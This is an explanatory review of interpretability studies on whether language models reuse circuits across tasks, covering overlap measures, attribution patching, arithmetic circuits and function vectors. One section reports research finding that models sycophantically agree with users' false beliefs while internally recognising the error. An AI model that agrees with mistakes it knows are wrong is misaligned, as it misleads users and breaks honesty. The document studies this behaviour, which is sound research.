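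The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. However, some of XL's top heads for the name task still acted as mover heads on the colour task. A larger model may have many heads that can do the same job, and two tasks may rely on different ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with around a billion parameters and found that the heads responsible for the name task and the type of attention pattern they use differ from model to model.

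### Continuing a sequence

Tasks with a common abstract structure should be more likely to share components. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three such tasks in GPT-2 Small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. They removed components one at a time by replacing each one's activity with its average on scrambled sequences, and kept those needed to retain 80% of the model's performance.

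Four attention heads were important to all three tasks. Removing any one of them from the circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. One of the four detects neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it linked the months to each other but not the numerals. Two later heads pass information about the most recent members to the end of the text, and the MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member. The model's top prediction usually became correct only after this block.

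Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. When they removed the heads in each of the model's sequence circuits, it failed 98% to 100% of two-digit additions and 92% to 96% of subtractions. Removing random heads made it fail 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. The heads also affected how the model handled sequences of Spanish number words and months.

Addition therefore depends on heads that matter for counting, but this is weaker evidence of reuse than the results for the three sequence tasks. Comparing against random sets of heads doesn't control for how important the removed heads are to the model overall, and removing enough important heads could break arithmetic even if they do nothing specific to numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the attention patterns also show what the shared heads do.

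### Circuits for editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) chose tasks whose relationships they knew in advance. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations and combinations of them. Given A B C D, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" adds another D, "repeat" returns the whole string twice, "reverse" gives D C B A, "swap" gives D B C A and "shift" gives B C D A. The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one.

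Each circuit was found with an adaptation of Lepori and colleagues' mask method that applies masks to the activity of individual neurons in the attention and feedforward modules rather than to weights. When a mask removes a neuron, it replaces the neuron's activity with its average on the task. The masks are trained to make the masked network's output match the full network's.

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The copy and repeat circuits kept about 13% and 20% of the neurons, and random sets of those sizes would have an index of 0.09. Reverse, swap and shift, which all reorder the string, had indices of 0.36 to 0.42 with one another. Some of this overlap may come from the architecture, because in every operation the half of the model that writes the output has to fetch information from the half that reads the input. Most of the copy circuit's neurons in the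 writing half are in the modules that do this.

Mondorf and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other operations. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, which makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it, but the copy circuit could not repeat strings. On swap problems, the copy circuit's output had a similarity of 0.64 to the full model's, where 1 means identical. Copying and swapping give different results only at the first and last symbols, and at those positions the similarity was 0.01.

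Circuits that shared many neurons could not always do each other's tasks. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped most with each other but did worse on one another's tasks than many pairs with less overlap. One reason could be that the removed neurons' activity is replaced with averages from the circuit's own task. These averages may contain information about which operation to perform and keep the circuit doing that operation regardless of the prompt. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on what the mask removes as well as what it keeps.

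Finally, they combined circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either of two masks. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo task, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union of swap and repeat reversed strings with 56% accuracy, compared with 27% for swap alone and 12% for repeat alone. However, the reverse circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy on its own but only 45% when combined with swap.

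These results suggest that parts of the circuits can work in other combinations. However, a union keeps more neurons than either circuit, and a mask that kept every neuron would perform all ten operations well. To test whether size alone explains the results, one could add as many random neurons to a circuit as the union adds and measure how much its abilities improve.

### Arithmetic in digits, words and code

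A language model could use the same components to add 44 and 22 whether the numbers are written as digits or words, or it could use different components for each. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on addition and subtraction written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They used the same gradient estimate as Han and colleagues to find the 1% of MLP neurons, rather than attention heads, that mattered most in each format.

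| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit overlapped with the digit circuit far more than expected by chance. Models whose English circuits overlapped more with their digit circuits were more accurate in English. With only 13 models, this could mean that better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

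Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the estimated importance of the neurons in the digit circuit. In English, the total was significantly higher for correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models. The model almost always answered incorrectly when the total was low, and a high total made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. Direct patching of these neurons supported the result, and random neurons had a much weaker relationship with accuracy.

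In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit from any of the four formats predicted accuracy in the other three, provided that the researchers found it using mostly correct answers. A circuit found using digit problems the model got wrong did not predict accuracy on problems written in words. The neurons that matter across formats therefore seem to be connected with successful arithmetic, not just with reading numbers. De Varda and colleagues note that their method doesn't identify which algorithm these neurons carry out.

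*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a similar core of neurons across symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. As the ranked lists of neurons for each format got longer, the three-way overlap peaked and then fell for all four arithmetic operations, whereas it would have kept rising if the rankings were random. The most important neurons are therefore shared, and those further down the lists are more specific to one format. De Varda and colleagues also cite earlier evidence, including Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, that multilingual models reuse circuits across languages.

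The same attention heads can also affect tasks in symbols and in ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and chose eight heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on the number of each symbol. They then gave the model 16 written reports and asked whether more of them supported one state than another, such as a shop being open or closed. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy on this second task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads could help weigh amounts of evidence, but both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might instead help turn any kind of evidence into one of these answers.

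### One copying error across many relations

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of language models to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, a model asked for the capital of China is more likely to answer "Tokyo" if the prompt already contains "The capital of Japan is Tokyo". Earlier work found attention heads that contribute to this error and described them as largely specific to individual relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested that description on 19 relations in four families, which included parts of objects, attributes such as colour, and categories such as birds.

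One study used learned masks to rank the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much removing them reduced the error, and kept the top 80. It ran this search separately on each relation, each family of relations, and a mixture of all the relations. The set from the mixture shared an average of 40.25 heads with each family's set and 32.84 with each relation's set. Two random sets of 80 would share 80²/1,024, or 6.25, on average.

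Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 general heads appeared in at least one relation's set. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the general heads. The average overlaps are more convincing, although some similarity is likely because the mixture contains examples of every relation.

Zheng and Shi scored each set by dividing the improvement from removing its heads by the harm that the irrelevant fact had done, so a score of 1 means that the removal exactly cancels the harm. The general set scored 1.46, the single-relation sets averaged 1.40 and the family sets averaged 1.31. When they excluded the general heads from the family rankings and took the next best heads, the score fell to 0.96. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely found scored 0.08.

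A set of heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family and worst on relations from other families. Zheng and Shi conclude that each set combines a general core with smaller contributions from heads specific to the family or to the relation. The general core did less damage than the single-relation sets when the model had to complete facts without a distracting sentence.

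Scores well above 1 mean that removing the heads overcorrects, so the heads probably contribute to copying from context beyond this particular error, which would fit a general copying mechanism like the mover heads. But all 19 relations share a prompt format and produce the same kind of mistake, so the study shows reuse across many kinds of content within one task rather than across very different tasks.

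### Sycophancy and false statements

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the heads involved in sycophancy with those that distinguish true statements from false ones. Pandey measured how much each head's average output changed between prompts where the user was right and those where the user was wrong, and then between true and false statements on other topics.

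For each of two tasks, Pandey listed the top √N heads in a model with N heads, so that two random lists would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13 heads. Across 12 models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%, and the overlap was far above chance in every model.

Two tasks could also share heads just because both rely on the same layers. Pandey therefore shuffled the heads' scores only within each layer, and the overlap remained highly significant in all eight models tested this way. Tasks about sentiment and topic, which have nothing to do with correctness, gave a more demanding baseline, and the overlap with them was 4 to 7 times chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a version of the factual task that didn't involve judging correctness still shared 5 of the top 15 heads with sycophancy.

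By that standard, some of the other overlaps are less impressive. Pandey also compared sycophancy with prompts that instruct the model to lie. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same for both, but in Gemma-2-2B only 6 of 15 were, barely more than in the version without correctness. Path patching in Gemma-2-2B provides better evidence. The effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual judgement. The correlations were similarly high in Microsoft's Phi-4.

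However, removing the shared heads affected the two tasks very differently. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey interprets this to mean that the heads control whether the model gives in to the user, not whether it can recognise an error. Other heads may be able to take over factual judgement, but the result is still evidence against a single part that both tasks need.

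Pandey also tested agreement on matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer. Many of the same heads were among the most active, but they wrote in a nearly orthogonal direction in the residual stream. The cosine between the opinion and factual directions was below 0.14 in absolute value, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and factual judgement. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.)

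*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that when different tasks used the same attention head, the head's outputs often differed between tasks. But when two styles of prompt specified the same task, on average 73% of the heads that represented the task were the same, and these shared heads produced the same outputs.

A head can respond to different parts of the same prompt when the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which connections exist between points A, B and C. The models had to determine either whether there is a path from A to C through B or whether A connects to C directly. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head.

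Mohapatra and Bassett also used two simpler tasks, each about one fact. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they edited activity in an early layer to switch the model from one task to the other without changing the prompt. The same later heads then responded mainly to the other fact, and their influence on later parts of the model changed too. If only the fact they responded to had changed, the heads could still have been performing one general operation, reading whichever fact the task required.

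## Whether overlapping circuits show a shared algorithm

Two circuits can overlap because their tasks share an algorithm, or because both tasks need parts that the model uses for almost everything. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including the one that found a 78% overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, do not distinguish between these explanations. In their own test, they remove one task's circuit and measure how much worse the model performs on other tasks.

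The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying an indirect object, answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and answering two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### Attribution patching

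Attribution patching is the gradient estimate that Han and colleagues used to avoid a separate run for every neuron. Suppose a component's activity is a on the original prompt and a′ on an altered prompt with a different answer, and L is the log-probability of the original answer. The estimated effect of patching the component is

(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

If a neuron's activity changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated change in L is 3 × −0.1 = −0.3. A head's output is a list of numbers, so its score is the sum of these products over the list.

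The estimate treats L as a straight line, so it can fail where L is flat. Suppose L equals the neuron's activity up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activity is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching would lower L by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activities of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change in activity, −3, gives an estimate of −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1.

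Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG, with five points, and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They then calculated three quantities:

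- Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 70 components and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, the share is 88.6%.
- Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of the same size and composition. If a model's accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 70% without the random set and falls to 20% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 20)/90, or 0.56.
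- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and 40 on average without the others, the gap is 20 points.

| Parts | Method | Median consistency | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
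| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of an example's circuit recurs. That is still far above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 random sets of this size. The contrast between components and neurons held when Li and Subramani replaced activity with its average instead of setting it to zero. Removing a task's own circuit then did more damage than removing another task's by 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and by 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

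The near-zero gap under EAP-IG is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it looks, particularly in the Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and nearly all of a circuit's roughly 24 components are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.85 or more. Removing almost every MLP block would also break nearly any task, so the damage could hardly be specific to one task. In addition, too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a random control set of the same composition.

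The RelP circuits have an average necessity of only 0.11, so removing them does little more harm than removing random components, and they may leave out much of what each task depends on. The average gap of 5.4 points comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1.

Li and Subramani also divided pairs of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to each task, this time counting only components that appeared in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. But removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% on the others, so some whole components can be fairly task-specific. In the two Llama models, addition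 is also the only task whose example circuits contain essentially all 28 MLP blocks, so its exclusive components probably include whole blocks that other tasks use less.

### Superposition and shared infrastructure

Circuits for different tasks would share coarse parts even if every task had its own mechanism, because of superposition. A network represents a feature, such as "this token is a number", as a direction in its activity. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than d features if their directions are nearly at right angles, or if few features are active at once.

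For example, a network can store three features in two dimensions by spacing their directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along either other direction gives −0.5. A neuron that turns negative values into zero removes this interference. If the first two are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together.

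Deleting the component that holds these two dimensions would harm performance on every task that uses any of the three features. The more features a component holds, the more tasks will depend on it for unrelated reasons.

Some components may also perform general functions that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks store knowledge, put tokens into a usable form or adjust information about position. They did not test this, but they examined the other three components, all attention heads. One puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that have nothing useful to copy. Another puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, especially digits in the addition task, truth values in the logic task and names in the indirect-object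 task. The third attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

The second head is a plausible case of reuse, since finding the tokens that matter is useful in all these tasks. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that their results as a whole may arise because training favours general operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt, that help a model generalise. Low specificity is a fault only if tasks ought to have distinct circuits, and on this reading the shared components are worth studying for their own sake. The experiments fit this reading but don't distinguish it from superposition, because removing a shared component would harm many tasks in either case.

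### Neurons, features and domains

Comparing smaller components, such as neurons, avoids some of this ambiguity. The neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, had Jaccard indices between 0.35 and 0.56. No other pair of tasks scored above 0.19.

Neurons can hold several features too, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, where each item is meant to stand for one feature. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits but almost as specific, with an average gap of 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were also more consistent on average, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of that difference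 came from addition.

Results from the indirect-object task suggest why so little recurs. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The recurring features apparently represented the sentence template, while the features that picked out the name changed from example to example. A consensus circuit can be specific to a task because the task's prompts have a distinctive format, and the circuit's neurons may not compute the answer.

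Han and colleagues found more neurons shared across tasks because they tested many related tasks. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for one task by replacing their activity with that from an altered prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

The drop in accuracy varied by domain. For language neurons, it was 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The corresponding figures were 32.0% and 3.0% for formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and code, 16.0% and 4.1% for physical reasoning, and only 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning. The overall average mostly reflects formal reasoning, because that domain has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons.

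Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could account for some of the overlap. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 is much weaker than the main models, so it may also represent word meanings less distinctly. However, an effect of domain remained after further controls for prompt similarity.

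The important neurons for the four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so comparing whole MLP blocks would have shown heavy overlap even though the domains share few of these neurons.

### What a shared head does in each task

Using prompts about connections between points, Mohapatra and Bassett found that even a head two tasks clearly share can respond to different facts in each. They measured how strongly a head responded to a fact by changing that fact from absent to present and calculating the squared distance between the head's two outputs. If the squared distances for three facts are 8, 1 and 1, the first fact accounts for 80% of the head's total response.

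Editing an early layer to switch the task from the first fact to the second raised the second fact's share of the response in two later heads, by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen3-14B. After the edit, both models gave the other task's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits never changed an answer.

Results from the rest of the network suggest that these heads may still have one general function, reading whichever fact the task requires. On a scale where 1 means a head has switched completely from one fact to the other, the median late-layer head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. When nearly every late head switches, the model probably selects the fact earlier, and these heads receive information that is already filtered. Restoring either of the two heads to its original output reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change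 in the answer.

Mohapatra and Bassett measured a head's influence on later parts of the model by pushing its activity slightly up and down along a fixed direction and recording the response there. After the edit, the pattern of these influences was closer to the normal pattern for the other task, with the squared distance between the two falling by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

They also made small changes to one head's output to estimate its effect on a later head, both before and after the edit. They then tested how well these estimates predicted the effect of a separate change to the first head. Compared with using the average of the two estimates, using the estimate for the current task reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The connection may have changed less in Qwen, or linear prediction may work less well there.

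The clearest comparison comes from versions of the models fine-tuned on such problems. The models had to determine whether two connections were both present, so each connection affected the answer only if the other was there. The researchers added the same change to a head's output with the other connection present and with it absent. The later head's squared response was 1.40 times as strong in Gemma, and 1.53 times as strong in Qwen, when the connection could affect the answer. A component's contribution therefore depends partly on the state of the network that receives its output, which a list of shared heads does not show.

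### A common plan in different components

Tasks can also follow a similar sequence of steps in mostly different components. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The method copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, keeps the prompt the same and measures how far an internal signal for the instruction recovers. If the signal is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.35 after copying, the component restores 25% of the difference.

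Sun and colleagues studied six instructions, such as avoiding commas, adding a title or writing entirely in capitals. Each seemed to involve the same sequence, in which neurons in early layers help form the signal, attention heads in middle layers gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. But the most important heads and neurons had only limited overlap between instructions. Transplanting the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually recovered that instruction best and the others only partly.

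The six tasks could therefore use similar procedures without reusing the same parts, much as Csordás and colleagues' small networks learned addition twice. But the sequence is described so broadly that many unrelated computations might fit it. The researchers also worked it out mainly on the capitals task, and chose the six instructions because each had a strong enough internal signal to study.

Weight patching also picked out different components from activation patching. On the capitals task, it picked out early neurons, while activation patching mostly picked out heads in middle layers. Removing those heads severely impaired the ability, but restoring them alone recovered little of it, so they seem to route a signal that originates elsewhere. Two studies of the same tasks could therefore disagree about reuse because one compares the components that route the signal and the other compares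 those that produce it.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap doesn't prove that two mechanisms are different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models. In this task, a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and must continue with D. The sequences used words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture.

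The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches within a single word-frequency band, so the differences may not reflect specialized mechanisms. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands had in common achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activity between bands had no reliable effect on the computation.

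Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Their search goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one the model can do without. When either of two connections is enough, small differences in the data determine which one survives. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests found the difference.

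Overlap is also a poor predictor of whether one circuit can replace another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with two people or three. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs whose circuits failed on each other's variant, 0.55 for pairs whose circuits transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs whose circuits transferred in both.

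The choice of attribution method can affect circuit overlap more than the choice of task. For the same task, Li and Subramani's component-level EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit.

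Chance differences in the data add further noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces unstable results to scores that vary between inputs, averages taken over a limited dataset, and a cut-off that turns small differences in score into the presence or absence of a connection. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates for one task activate distinct circuits, so part of the difference between two tasks' circuits may come from the wording of their prompts.

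### Evidence needed for a claim of reuse

Overlap between two tasks' circuits should be compared with a realistic upper limit as well as the baseline of unrelated tasks. The overlap between circuits found from two halves of one task's data can serve as that limit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made this comparison for models that grade text. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two grading tasks shared about half or more of their components, and circuits from two halves of one task's data shared at least as much. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the overlap between tasks. But the overlap could still come from components that every task needs, and only a comparison with unrelated tasks can rule that out.

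The study should also report the result for more than one type of component and more than one attribution method. If two tasks share MLP blocks but not neurons, the evidence supports little more than a common location.

If two tasks share an algorithm, removing the part their circuits have in common should harm both tasks and largely spare unrelated ones. This difference, the specificity gap, can appear only if the circuits are small enough. If removing either circuit reduces every task to guessing, the gap will be zero regardless of what the tasks share.

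Transfer tests can show whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) ran a model on one task while keeping only the connections in another task's circuit at their normal values. They replaced the activity in all other connections with activity from an altered prompt, then calculated how much of the normal result remained. For example, if the right answer leads by 4 logits on the original prompt, trails by 4 on the altered prompt and leads by 2 when only the circuit is intact, the circuit preserves (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the normal result.

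The tasks also varied the input separately from the computation it required. In five models, the circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were relatively similar. But the circuit for calculating an expression differed from the circuit for spelling it out, so the similarity depended on more than the input. The circuit for finding the first operation in an expression and the circuit for finding the most deeply nested phrase in a sentence could not do each other's task, although both tasks involve nested structure.

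Some pairs of circuits transferred better than their overlap suggested. Kisako and colleagues think a few influential connections may serve several tasks. If so, an index that counts all connections equally would understate what the tasks have in common. Transfer can overstate what tasks have in common if a circuit is too large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also calculate them reasonably well, probably because its fixed size meant it included connections that spelling didn't need. In Qwen3-8B, spelling circuits transferred less when the researchers used the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of the normal result.

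The test must also keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from the selected components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Finally, researchers have to check what the shared part does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines whether arithmetic neurons shared across formats apply the same heuristics in each. A more direct test is to predict the model's new answer, then transplant the part's activity from one task into the other. For example, if a component stores the first operand of a sum in both formats, transplanting its activity from a sum in digits that starts with 7 should make the model use 7 as the first operand of a sum written in words. A change in accuracy alone would show only that the component matters.

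## Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France →", it continues with "Paris", which it usually doesn't do if it sees only "France →". The model's weights are the same whether the examples show capitals or translations, so the information about which task to perform must be somewhere in its activity. Researchers have found parts of that activity that they can copy into the model's processing of another prompt, and the model then performs the task without examples.

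### Compressing the examples into one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, propose that the model works in two steps. If S is the set of examples, x the new query and T the transformer, then

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Step A turns the examples into a vector θ, and step f applies θ to the query. If this is right, f needs only θ and x, and the examples are no longer necessary once the model has computed θ. Hendel and colleagues tested this as follows:

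1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", so that θ can't contain the answer to the real query.
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This hidden state is θ, which they call a task vector.
3. Run the model on "France →" alone, and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

(In model editing, "task vector" means something else, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights.)

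The experiments covered 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms, verb forms, facts and simple operations on letters and lists, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10% to 20% without it. The transplant worked best at a layer around the middle of the network.

In normal use, the later layers can also attend to the examples, so they might not rely on the task vector θ. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

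These results locate a specification of the task but reveal little about what carries it out. Every layer after L belongs to f, so all tasks use f by definition. Those layers could contain one flexible routine that θ adjusts, or a separate routine for each task, with θ selecting one. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model constructs or uses the vector.

### Summing the outputs of a few heads

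Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. For each head a and task t, they averaged the head's output at the last token over a set of prompts Pₜ that demonstrate the task:

āₜ = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in Pₜ

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might pair Japan with Santiago. In such a prompt, the examples no longer show a consistent rule. They replaced one head's output with āₜ and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer y. If p̃ is the shuffled prompt and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y, the head's causal indirect effect is

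CIE(a) = f(p̃ | a := āₜ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over prompts and then over all the tasks, and kept the heads with the highest averages as a set H. The function vector for task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the heads in H

H contains 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2 model. Todd and colleagues added vₜ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples.

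| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors gave 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

The vectors also worked in prompts very different from the originals. Todd and colleagues put words into five ordinary sentence openings, such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means'. GPT-J produced the word's antonym at most 2.7% of the time without the antonym vector and 46% to 68% of the time with it. With the English-to-French vector, it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

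Function vectors seem to do more than indicate what kind of word should come next. When Todd and colleagues decoded the vectors into vocabulary, the capitals vector gave city names and the plurals vector gave plural nouns. But a vector they constructed to match the antonym vector's top 100 words produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Matching the entire vocabulary raised this to 39.6%, but the same procedure reached only 29.0% for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original vector. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains, which suggests that they work by triggering further computation in later layers.

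### Heads chosen for their average effect

Todd and colleagues describe the heads in H as a mechanism common to many tasks, but part of that generality comes from how they selected the heads. With 40 tasks, a head that raises the correct answer's probability by 0.30 on one task and does nothing on the others has an average effect of 0.0075. A head that raises it by 0.02 on every task has an average effect of 0.02 and ranks higher, even though the first head matters far more to its own task. The method then uses the same heads to make every vector, so the fact that the vectors share heads isn't a finding.

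The vectors work well even though they all come from the same ten heads. If each task's specification passed through its own heads, those ten would have missed most of them, and the vectors would have been weak for most tasks. However, a head can have a high average effect because of only a few tasks. For example, a head with an effect of 0.4 on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest averages 0.04.

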